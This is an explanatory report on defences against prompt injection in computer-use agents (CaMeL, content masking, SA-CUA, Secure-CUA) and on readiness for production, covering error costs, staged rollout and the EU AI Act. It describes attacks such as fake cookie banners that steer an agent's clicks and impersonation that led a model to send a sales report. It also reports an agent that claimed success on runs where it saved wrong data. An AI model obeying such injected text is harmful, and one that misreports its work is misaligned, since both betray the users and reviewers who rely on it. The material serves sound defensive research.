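Reviewers miss many wrong actions, so it would help to need fewer approvals. Some approvals exist only because text on a page might have misled the agent, and the depot could drop those if outsiders' text couldn't change what the agent does. Four research systems from 2026 try to prevent such changes by following the same basic rule, that the model that decides on actions must not read text an outsider can write.

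### Separating the planner from the reader

Suppose a note in the supplier's message box says that delivery moves to Thursday and that customers must confirm their password at a link. In an ordinary agent, one model receives the note along with the rest of the screen and may follow the instruction.

Under the rule, the agent uses two models, a planner and a reader. The planner chooses the actions based on the clerk's instruction and never receives the note. The reader does receive it, but can't click or type. When the planner needs the delivery date, the harness passes its question to the reader and accepts only a date in reply, so the request for a password never reaches the planner. The programmer Simon Willison called this the "dual LLM" (large language model) pattern in 2023.

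The reader can still return a wrong date, so the pattern protects the agent's choice of actions better than the values it uses in them.

The pattern works well for agents that call structured tools, because a planner can write a call such as `send_email(to, subject, body)` without reading any email. When the agent works through a screen, the planner normally needs a screenshot to find a button, and that screenshot may also show a stranger's message.

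### CaMeL: planning before seeing the screen

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, solve this problem by never showing the planner the screen. They adapt CaMeL, an earlier system for agents that call structured tools. The planner receives the user's instruction and writes a complete program before the agent does anything. The program needs a branch for every situation it might meet. For the depot's order, a simplified version might begin like this:

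```python
if check("Is a cookie banner visible?"):
    click(find("the button that rejects cookies"))
if check("Is this the login page?"):
    log_in()
click(find("the search field"))
```

While the program runs, the reader looks at the screen and answers the `check` and `find` questions. An injected message can't add a step, because the program is already complete.

These programs average 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches in a benchmark of structured tools. A person could in principle approve the whole program before it starts, but the depot's clerk can't be expected to read that much code.

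Foerster and colleagues report that the system keeps up to 57% of the performance of the most capable models, but they count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The 57% is the share of 109 OSWorld tasks, all of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the protection. With the protection, a single attempt succeeded on 28% of them. The 28% is more relevant to the depot, because it can't place an order five times and keep the best result.

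An attacker can also exploit steps already in the program, an attack the researchers call branch steering. They hid a fake cookie banner in an advertisement. When the program looked for a cookie banner, the reader returned the position of the fake one, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped only some versions of the attack. A second model could not reliably distinguish fake banners from real ones.

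In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness. Their program was meant to upvote a forum post, but planted content made the reader return the position of another post's downvote button. The attack worked in four of five runs, even though the program ran as written.

### Masking the regions that outsiders can write in

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows the planner the page with the untrusted parts hidden. The site's owner marks the regions that may contain outsiders' text, and the system replaces each with a labelled placeholder such as "user comment". The planner can then work step by step as usual. If it needs something from a hidden comment, it sends the reader a question and specifies whether the answer must be yes or no, a number, a date, or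 one option from a list, so the answer can't carry a new instruction.

Marking a site takes little work. The researchers needed 15 to 30 rules for each of three large websites. The depot could also write rules for the portal's message box without the supplier's cooperation. The researchers did this for GitLab, a site for software projects, by adding their marks through a proxy between the site and the browser.

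On 100 tasks across ten test websites, masking barely affected how many tasks the agents completed, but it multiplied the cost by 1.05 to 1.84. About 15% of tasks cost less, which the researchers attribute to less clutter on the screen. In a separate test with injections planted on the pages, no attack succeeded.

The limits on answers are a problem when a task needs free text. The planner needs a sentence to find out what a customer is asking for, but the reader can return one only if the user approves it. This brings back some of the approvals that the depot hoped to avoid.

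An attacker can also make the reader give a false answer of the right type, such as "yes" instead of "no". If the agent is choosing between two items, one false answer may make it pick the wrong one. As one remedy, Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm sensitive actions.

If nobody has marked a site, a model can propose the marks from the page's structure, with all the text removed. By the researchers' own figures, the method missed about 7% of the kinds of untrusted element on Booking.com, none on Reddit and roughly 10% on GitLab. Seip and colleagues, who have a competing system, tested the method on their own collection of web pages and found it left 37% to 44% of untrusted free text visible. They count anything an outsider can change as untrusted, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Even a 10% miss rate is too high for a guarantee, since an attacker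 needs only one visible message.

*Prismata* (2026) also infers the marks from a page's structure. It then limits the agent to actions within the task's scope, so an injection that gets through can do less.

### SA-CUA: hiding everything by default

SA-CUA, a system by Seip and colleagues, starts with the whole screen masked and reveals only the elements that fixed rules mark as trusted. A missing rule therefore hides a harmless button from the planner instead of showing it a hostile message. The rules refer to the accessibility tree, so they can cover desktop programs as well as websites. A model proposes the rules from a copy of the tree that shows the length of each text but not its content. A final check reads the text but can only remove rules. SA-CUA also blocks clicks and typing in masked areas.

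On 160 hand-labelled screens, the rules exposed no untrusted free text. They also hid 62% to 77% of the trusted elements, depending on which model proposed the rules.

Many tasks need a value from the hidden text. Suppose a user asks the agent to install a Python package that prints coloured text, which somebody has recommended in a forum post. SA-CUA can handle it like this:

1. A classifier checks that the request describes the package well enough for the system to verify it later. It would send a request such as "follow the instructions on screen" back to the user.
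2. The planner opens the forum post, whose text is masked, and requests a package name from the reader.
3. The reader returns `termcolor`. SA-CUA checks that this has the form of a package name and stores it without showing it to the planner.
4. A model that sees neither the post nor the stored name answers the question "Which package prints coloured text?" from its general knowledge.
5. Ordinary code compares the two names. If they match, the planner receives the name and can type the installation command. If they don't, the agent can't use the name unless another check confirms it.

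Asking a second model whether the name from the post is correct would be less safe, because the supposed name could contain text written to persuade that model to accept it. Finding the name on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, isn't enough either, because anyone, including an attacker, can register a package there.

The depot would have a similar problem if someone claimed in a message that HF-2270 had replaced HF-2207. A model's training data is unlikely to show whether this is true, so SA-CUA would have to check the supplier's own catalogue or the depot's parts list. If neither confirmed the change, a person would have to decide.

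Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with CaMeL for computer use. The table shows their results with the model Qwen3.8-27B.

| Test | Unprotected agent | CaMeL | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 tasks with a harmful step presented as necessary | 95.4% completed, 46.2% attacked | 18.5% completed, 0% attacked | 86.2% completed, 0% attacked |
| 78 tasks with a false value | 53.4% completed, 43.6% attacked | 18.8% completed, 0% attacked | 50.9% completed, 0% attacked |
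| 36 desktop tasks, no attack | 58.3% completed | 8.3% completed | 30.6% completed |
| 99 web tasks, no attack | 90.9% completed | 9.1% completed | 50.5% completed |

"Attacked" means that the attack succeeded in at least one of three runs. The 65 tasks come from an adapted version of RedTeamCUA, a benchmark of attacks on computer-use agents.

Part of SA-CUA's lead over CaMeL on those 65 tasks comes from receiving clearer instructions. When SA-CUA's classifier rejected an instruction as too vague, SA-CUA received a clearer one, while CaMeL had to work with the original. But SA-CUA still led by 98.7% to 37.3% when the instruction named everything precisely.

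Masking seems to provide most of the protection. When the researchers removed value verification and the ban on clicking in masked areas, attacks succeeded on only 1.5% of the tasks with a harmful step and 3.8% of those with a false value.

SA-CUA completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks as the unprotected agent. Some of those tasks require the agent to act on information that only its source can confirm. For example, a buyer may want a used laptop in good condition, but only the seller's description gives its condition. In successful runs with another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, SA-CUA also used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times after the discount for cached input.

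Seip and colleagues' test of Claude Opus 5 was too small to settle whether a stronger model is a better investment than a safer design. They ran ten of their harder attacks against the model, which had Anthropic's standard protections. It resisted all ten and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two, in both cases sending a sales report to somebody impersonating a colleague. Even with no successful attacks in ten against Opus 5, the true success rate of such attacks could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, and an attacker who studied the model might do better.

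### Secure-CUA: deciding how to use a text before reading it

Choudhary and colleagues combine masking with a short program for each action. In their example, a shop owner wants to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field, but the review tells the agent to paste it into the Title field instead. Before any model reads the review, the planner writes a program for the next action only. In simplified form:

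```python
review = query("review-1", "Return the full text", "text")
return Type("Description field", review)
```

The program fixes the destination in advance, so the review can supply only the text. The planner never receives that text, which the system stores under a label and inserts just before typing. Another model finds the Description field on the masked screenshot, so a misleading advertisement can't redirect the click as it could with CaMeL. The planner then gets a new masked view and writes the next program, so it can respond to changes on the page.

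The researchers tested Secure-CUA on 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, with three models and five runs per task. It completed 53.55% of them on average, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for CaMeL. CaMeL used the stronger GPT-5 as its planner in these tests, so its poor results in the tests by Seip and colleagues probably weren't due only to a weak model.

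Secure-CUA's average combines very different results. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, it beat the unprotected agent on all four websites, by 20.4 percentage points on one, but with Claude Opus 5 it lost up to 13.4 points. Secure-CUA used about 10% more tokens than the unprotected agent and took about three times as long.

None of these 400 tasks included an attack. The security claim depends on a mathematical proof that assumes the system has labelled all text from outsiders as untrusted. The researchers wrote the labelling rules by hand and tested only websites.

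The proof also doesn't cover whether the reader's answers are true. If the program types a delivery date from a message into the order form, a false date in the message ends up in the order. SA-CUA would try to verify the date first. Secure-CUA's design allows this risk, which may partly explain why it loses so little performance. However, the two systems were tested on different tasks and with different labels.

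### Do the assumptions hold for old software?

SA-CUA relies on a list of trusted websites and email contacts. The user draws it up once, but the depot would have to keep it up to date, for example by removing a salesperson who has left the supplier. The list doesn't help if a criminal takes over a trusted account. Seip and colleagues exclude such attacks, and Nikolić and colleagues assume that a site's owner is honest and has kept the site free of certain security flaws.

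These assumptions are reasonable for the depot's weekly order, which involves one known supplier and one portal. They are harder to meet for an agent that compares prices across dozens of unfamiliar shops. In their tests, Seip and colleagues had to treat GitHub as a reliable reference, although anyone can publish there, because some tasks had no other source to check against.

The accessibility tree is a bigger problem for old software. It has gaps even on major websites. Booking.com, for instance, leaves the visible price out of the tree and puts a copy for screen readers in a collapsed element beside it. SA-CUA masks anything it can't match to the tree, and it stops if it can't build a mask at all. This is safe, but it may prevent the agent from doing the job.

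If an old stock program draws its own buttons without describing them to the operating system, SA-CUA's planner would see a mostly black window. A remote desktop has the same problem, because the local computer receives only a picture of the remote screen. If the depot controls the remote machine, it could read the accessibility tree there.

The alternatives also have limits. Untrusted-content masking works only in a browser, and Choudhary and colleagues built and tested Secure-CUA only for websites. CaMeL could in principle work from pictures alone, but it completes few tasks.

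Even an ordinary desktop program with an accessibility tree can be difficult. In the email program Thunderbird, SA-CUA completed only 8% of the tasks with false values when it used Qwen3.8-27B, and 36% when it used GPT-5.6-Luna. These designs are therefore least useful for much of the software that has no API.

Some old programs don't need the protection, because they contain no text from outsiders. If only the depot's staff type into its stock program, the planner can safely see the whole window. The depot should first check for automatic imports, since a nightly update of suppliers' product descriptions would bring in outsiders' text.

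### Approvals that remain

Protection from injection keeps outsiders from choosing the agent's actions, but it doesn't prevent the agent's own mistakes. If the planner types 400 instead of 40, all four designs could let the order through, because the quantity field and the "Place order" button both belong to the supplier's trusted interface. SA-CUA also doesn't protect confidential information, so the agent could still send a supplier the delivery instructions with somebody's password at the bottom.

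Knowing where an instruction came from also doesn't show whether the depot has agreed to the result. Zhu and Wang distinguish protecting an agent's choice of action from authorising the action's effect. Suppose the price of HF-2207 rises from $25 to $35, so 40 filters cost $1,400 instead of $1,000. The new price is genuine and comes from a trusted part of the portal, but somebody with authority over the budget still has to accept it.

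A well-tested design of this kind could let the depot drop approvals for opening a supplier's message, following a link within the portal, or using a delivery date that the system has verified. The agent would still need approval to place an order or send a message in the depot's name, and an authorised person would still change the bank details by hand. The weekly order would therefore need the same single approval as before. An agent that reads strangers' emails all day would benefit much more, because many of its approval requests concern what those emails might make it do.

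## Which workloads are ready for production?

The same model can do well at one job and badly at another. GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% of the desktop tasks in the study by Zhou and colleagues, but only one of 28 workflows in *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026), which used Windows programs such as dental-records and payroll software. The two studies used different tasks and harnesses, and either could explain the gap. The depot therefore has to judge its whole weekly ordering process, including the portal, the harness and the clerk who approves the order.

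### Six conditions for readiness

A workload is ready for production when it meets six conditions:

1. The interface rarely changes, and somebody notices when it does.
2. The task is narrow enough to describe completely, including the cases the agent should leave alone.
3. The organisation can check the saved result without relying on the agent's report.
4. The organisation can afford the errors that nobody catches.
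5. The owner of the software permits automation.
6. A person is available for the cases the agent can't handle.

The depot's order meets most of these conditions. The portal looks the same every week, the outcome can be checked in the order history, a wrong order costs about $1,000 at worst, and the clerk works on Mondays. The depot still has to ask the supplier for permission.

Two studies offer some support for giving an agent one narrow, well-defined job. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of office work across several programs, Gemini 3 Flash completed 35.9% of tasks at the first level of complexity and 16.7% at the third, which requires conditional reasoning. *ReUseIt* (2025) reports an average success rate of 86.5% on six repetitive web tasks when the agent followed a reusable workflow with built-in checks. The tasks in the two studies differed too much to compare these rates directly.

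The agent also needs good instructions. Reintjes and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 78.6% of the workflows when experts wrote the instructions, and 50.0% when a model generated them from a screen recording of an expert at work.

The outcome check matters because a wrong result can look like a success. Reintjes and colleagues compared the saved files, records and returned values with what each task should have produced, and counted harmless failures separately. These are their results for three of the six agents, using the experts' instructions:

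| Agent | Correct | Failed without harm | Wrong result or unwanted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9% | 21.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6% | 96.4% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 did no damage, but it also did almost no work. Claude Opus 4.6 did the most useful work, but it reported success in all three of its harmful runs. In one run of the benchmark, an agent added a new dental patient and reported that it had finished, although it had saved the insurance number as 4212505 instead of 1234567890. Each agent attempted each task only once, so Opus's true rate of harmful runs, measured at 10.7%, could be from about 2% to 28%.

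The last condition requires more than having someone on call, because agents often don't recognise that they need help. GPT-5.2 handled only 25% of the impossible tasks in *WindowsWorld* correctly. If the supplier discontinued HF-2207, the depot's agent might order something similar instead of stopping. The harness should therefore send the case to the clerk whenever the item number on the form differs from the one in the instruction.

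### What organisations report from real use

Published counts of agents' mistakes at work are rare, and one of the most detailed covers an agent that works through MCP tools instead of the screen. *VIVID* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this agent, which processed 2,375 orders over three months at a state-owned tourism company in China. The average time per order fell from ten minutes to less than two, including human supervision, and the order team shrank from between 15 and 20 people to three. Fewer than 1% of the finished orders, at most 23, were wrong.

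The agent was much less accurate in a separate test without human correction. It had to find the right tool among its top five candidates, choose it, and fill in its arguments exactly:

0.8877 × 0.8245 × 0.8069 ≈ 59%

In daily use, employees can see the tool the agent has chosen and its arguments, and can change either before the agent continues. A gateway outside the model also checks each user's permissions. These controls probably explain much of the difference between the two figures. But the company used an earlier version of the system, and the test requests weren't the company's orders, so the difference doesn't measure how many errors the employees caught.

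Other organisations also limit how much their agents do without human involvement. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed developers of 86 agents in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of the systems depended mainly on people to evaluate their work. The 2025 data cover agents of all kinds, and many of the participants came from the researchers' own networks.

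Graebel, which manages employee relocations, is the closest match to the depot. Its service orders arrive by email, and staff used to type them into a platform with no API for this work. An agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio now extracts the details, checks them against business rules, and enters them through the screen. It passes exceptions, approvals and low-confidence cases to a person. Microsoft's *Graebel uses governed automation to modernize global relocation service orders* describes a pilot with a few common types of order, while Microsoft's *New and improved computer using agents* calls the agent "live today". Both may be true if the pilot handles real orders. Microsoft reports faster work and less manual effort, but doesn't give the number of orders, the error rate or the share of cases passed to people.

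Insurers also use agents for back-office work. Pace (2025), which sells them, announced that its agents were taking on thousands of hours of work in Prudential's life insurance business. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Pace*, an investor's account, reports tens of thousands of tasks a month across several large insurers. These figures don't show how much of the work was correct. The agent prepares a review with its sources, and an employee presses a single button to confirm and submit it, so there is an approval gate before the commitment, as at the depot.

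Amazon (2025) claims 90% reliability for Nova Act, its service for building browser agents, on workflows that early customers built. Under the AWS service card, *Amazon Nova Act*, a workflow succeeds only if it completes the task as specified, needs no manual correction, and meets standards of safety, fairness and reliability. If the 90% follows that definition, an agent filling in 1,000 forms would still leave about 100 that need somebody's attention.

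The customers Amazon names are at different stages. Hertz uses Nova Act to develop and test its car-rental websites, according to Amazon's *Building smarter agents*. In Amazon's *Useful, reliable agents from prototype to production*, Tyler Technologies says it saves hundreds of hours in testing. On the same page, the travel company Navan says it used one script to fill in payment forms for many hotel brands, but it still called its system a prototype.

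UiPath, a seller of automation software, quotes a customer who reports "excellent results" in production from its ScreenPlay agent. UiPath also claims that ScreenPlay is secure against prompt injection. AWS, by contrast, warns that it can't guarantee that its own agent, Nova Act, will deflect every attack. Given how often injections have succeeded in tests, AWS's warning is more credible. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* pointed out that Google had named no business customers for its computer-use tool by June 2026.

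These accounts are good evidence that companies use screen agents for real work and that people often approve the result. They are weak evidence of the agents' accuracy, because the companies that publish them have something to sell and mostly report hours and volumes instead of errors.

### What the vendors support

| Product | Status | Limit or warning |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Act | Generally available since December 2025 | 100 steps per task and 30 minutes per browser session |
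| Computer use in Copilot Studio | Generally available since May 2026 | Use as a step in a larger workflow was still moving into preview |
| Claude's computer use tool for developers | Generally available since August 2026 | Claude may still follow instructions in a page |
| Computer use in Claude Code's command-line version | Research preview in June 2026 | Needs an interactive session; not on Team or Enterprise plans |
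| Gemini computer use | Preview in September 2026 | Not for critical decisions, sensitive data or serious errors that nobody can correct |

A "generally available" product is one that its vendor sells and supports, but it may not be accurate enough for a particular job. In *Build agents to automate production UI workflows with Amazon Nova Act (GA)* (2025), AWS describes the agents as "highly reliable". In the service card, it tells customers to measure reliability on their own workflows and requires them to add suitable human oversight in high-risk fields such as healthcare and finance.

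The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) describes Copilot Studio's tool as suitable for unattended automation, and the agent can run on a cloud computer with nobody watching. The depot still has to decide whether the agent should place orders unattended.

Google suggests using its tool for form filling, software testing and research across websites. Filling in the depot's order is one of these uses, but the warning applies to submitting it if nobody can correct a wrong order in time. Google's prompt-injection detection is optional, and a developer has to turn it on.

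### What 1,000 forms would cost

Suppose an organisation enters 1,000 forms a month into a portal (all figures here are invented). If a clerk needs 4 minutes per form, the job takes about 67 hours a month.

An agent now fills in the forms and gets 3% of them wrong. A clerk spends 30 seconds approving each one, catches 90% of the errors, and takes 4 minutes to correct each error caught:

- wrong forms: 1,000 × 0.03 = 30
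- caught and corrected: 30 × 0.9 = 27, which leaves 3
- time for approvals: 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 minutes
- time for corrections: 27 × 4 = 108 minutes
- total: 608 minutes, or about 10 hours

If an hour of the clerk's time costs $30, the organisation saves about $1,700 in wages. The three remaining errors cost $15 in total at $5 each and $15,000 at $5,000 each, so the organisation gains in the first case and loses heavily in the second, although the agent and the clerk are equally accurate in both. Before the cost of the software, the organisation breaks even at about $565 per remaining error.

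That comparison assumes that a clerk working by hand makes no mistakes. If the clerk gets 1% of forms wrong and nobody checks them, ten errors remain, so the agent saves both time and money even at $5,000 per error. If the clerk gets only 0.1% wrong, one error remains, and the agent adds two. In general, the agent leaves fewer errors when

*e* × (1 − *d*) < *c*

where *e* is the agent's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *c* is the error rate of a clerk working alone. An organisation that has never measured *c* can't tell whether the agent is an improvement.

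The 90% is also optimistic. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. The table instead uses refusal rates from two experiments on approval prompts. The rate was about 76% for volunteers who saw the best prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues, and 13.6% for Anthropic's paid testers.

| Share of errors caught | Errors left | Cost at $5 each | Cost at $5,000 each |
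|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.0 | $15 | $15,000 |
| 76% | 7.3 | $36 | $36,300 |
| 13.6% | 25.9 | $130 | $129,600 |

Neither experiment involved forms, so these rows only show how much depends on the reviewer. The volunteers also refused about 14% of harmless requests. If the clerk similarly rejected about 14% of correct forms and spent 4 minutes rechecking each one, the monthly total would rise from 10 hours to about 20. That is still much less than 67 hours, so it is safer to assume the time savings than the accuracy.

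An automatic outcome check can improve *d* without taking more of the clerk's time. If the form data come from a spreadsheet, the harness can compare every saved field with the corresponding cell. This works less well for a company like Graebel, whose data arrive in emails, because the agent may misread an email and the saved record would then match the agent's mistake.

### Reviewing only some of the work

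The organisation could save more time if the clerk reviewed only the forms most likely to be wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, offer a method for choosing them. They work mainly at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Their method looks for the cheapest rule that still meets a target:

minimise *C*(π) subject to *R*(π) ≥ *Y*

Here π is a rule for sending cases to a person, *C* is the total cost of the agent and the reviewers, *R* is the share of finished cases that are correct, and *Y* is the required share. The organisation chooses the rule using one set of cases, then tests it unchanged on a separate set to check that it doesn't suit only the first.

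The researchers tested the rule with 16 agent systems and 750 audits of medical records. In one audit, the agent had to establish whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence in its answer, and the rule used these confidence levels to select answers for a clinician to review. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, but to reach a target of 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Claude Sonnet 5's. GPT-5.4 would therefore need 96 more reviews per 1,000 audits, even though it ranks slightly higher on accuracy alone.

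The likely reason is that Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its mistakes. However, a 76% target is too low for most office work, and these agents read records through tools instead of a screen. A rule based on confidence also fails when the agent is confidently wrong, as Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have been in the three harmful runs it reported as successes. The method suits work where a missed error does little harm. For purchases, the depot should keep reviewing every order.

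### Three groups of workloads

| Type of control | Workloads |
|---|---|
| Limits and sampling | Interface tests; read-only collection; data entry if the harness checks every saved record or the agent saves only drafts |
| Approval of each commitment | Orders, claims and messages; other data entry in live records |
| No unattended use | Payments; access changes; medical or legal commitments |

Interface testing is the safest workload to start with. The agent works in a test system, and if it reports a fault that doesn't exist, a developer loses a few minutes. A missed fault does no extra harm as long as the agent's tests supplement existing ones. Vendors' customer stories also describe this use more often than most others. The agent still needs a sandbox, because even a coding or testing job can expose a secret key.

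Read-only collection can't change a record, but it can be incomplete, as when the screen agent in Reflex's test missed three of four reviews. If a page shows "324 results", the harness should check that the agent collected 324 rows. Checking only a sample may not reveal missing rows, because every row in the sample could be correct while half the list is missing. The depot shouldn't treat price collection as read-only if another program uses the prices to place orders automatically.

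Reversible data entry belongs with these two only if every record is checked automatically or the agent prepares a draft for a person to submit. Otherwise, it belongs with orders and claims. A clerk can correct a wrong phone number in seconds, but the results of Reintjes and colleagues count against relying on sampling to find such errors, since a random check of one record in ten would miss most of the wrong ones.

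Agents can be used for orders, claims and messages if an authorised person approves each one. The tourism company, Graebel and the insurers all kept people involved in comparable work. There is less evidence for screen agents than for agents with tools, but the approval and the outcome check limit the damage if an agent is less accurate than its vendor claims.

For the last group, an agent can prepare the work, but an authorised person has to approve it or carry out the final step. A payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover, and a wrong access change can give an intruder lasting control.

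The clinical results in *GraphFlow* (2026) don't justify letting an agent make medical commitments alone. The paper describes a system for formally verifiable workflows that ran 8,728 times in clinics, and 97.08% of the runs finished. Each run included one attempt to create an order in the electronic health record. But a finished run isn't necessarily correct, and the paper warns against applying the completion rate to the later clinical steps, which the system didn't fully monitor.

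A very small payment might be an exception. If a prepaid card holds $20 and works with only one merchant, the worst loss is $20, so the calculation is similar to the one for the $5 form. This is an inference from the calculation, and an organisation should test it like any other workload.

### Starting small

A staged rollout lets the organisation measure the agent's error rates on its own work before depending on the agent. The thresholds below suit the 1,000 forms, and an organisation facing more harmful errors would need stricter ones.

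| Stage | What the agent does | Advance when |
|---|---|---|
| Test account | Enters 50 old forms six times each | At most 9 of 300 results are wrong, with no changes outside the form |
| Shadow work | Prepares 500 new forms without submitting them, while clerks work as usual | At most 8 forms are wrong |
| Approval of every form | Submits each form after a clerk approves it | Over 1,000 forms, fewer errors remain than clerks used to leave, and reviewers catch 9 of 10 planted errors |
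| Sampling | Submits forms alone; the harness checks every record and a clerk checks one in ten | This is the last stage, and only for the first group of workloads |

Before the first stage, somebody has to write down what counts as a correct result. Reintjes and colleagues do this with a "task contract", which specifies the starting state, the intended result, and which changes the agent may and may not make. Their harness starts each run in a fresh virtual machine and compares the data before and after. The organisation can do the same with a test account, and should include a few forms that cannot be completed to check whether they reach a person.

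Running each of the 50 forms six times shows whether the agent is consistent. *DeskCraft* (2026), a benchmark of professional desktop work, reports that agents often succeed on a workflow in one run and fail in the next. But six runs of one form aren't six independent tests, so 300 good results on 50 forms are weaker evidence about new forms than 300 good results on 300 different forms would be. The second stage therefore uses 500 forms that weren't used to write or adjust the agent's instructions.

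That stage allows at most 8 wrong forms in 500 so that the organisation can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3%. Although 15 errors would be 3% of the sample, they would be compatible with a true rate of almost 5%.

An organisation also needs rules for when to stop the agent or move it back a stage. It should stop the agent at once if the agent submits anything without a required approval or changes a record outside its task. If the weekly error rate exceeds the limit, or reviewers start missing planted errors, the work should go back one stage. If the portal is redesigned or the model is replaced, the work should go back to the test account. A model upgrade can make results worse, and Pan and colleagues found teams that kept old models running because newer ones had broken their agents' workflows.

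The teams in those interviews often started with their own employees as users, because mistakes there did less harm and people were nearby to catch them. Graebel started with a few common order types out of more than 30. The depot could likewise start with one filter and one delivery address.

The weekly order should stay at the third stage. At one order a week, the depot would need almost ten years to complete 500 live orders, so it can't collect enough evidence to drop the approval. Dropping it would also save only 26 minutes a year, since each of the 52 approvals takes 30 seconds.

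### Permission from the site's owner

The depot can let an agent use its login, but the supplier decides who may use the portal. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over this question in November 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser could shop in customers' Amazon accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, and an appeals court temporarily paused it later that month. Neither order finally decided whether a customer's permission is enough.

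The depot has a more immediate reason to ask: if the supplier's terms forbid automated access, it can close the account without going to court, leaving the depot without filters. A short written agreement could name the agent's login, the times it runs and the number of orders it may place. The agent's vendor may also restrict how it is used. AWS, for example, forbids customers to use Nova Act to access restricted or unauthorised content.

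### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, some uses will also legally require human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override or ignore its output, and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

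Ordering filters isn't a high-risk use under the Act, but screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance generally are. An agent that only copies a person's finished decision into a portal may be exempt because that is a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people. The duty therefore probably applies to an insurer that lets an agent assess applicants as well as enter the results.

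These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and the later one covers AI in products already subject to EU safety rules. An approval gate can help an insurer meet Article 14, but the insurer would still have to show that its reviewers have the time, information and authority to reject what the agent proposes.
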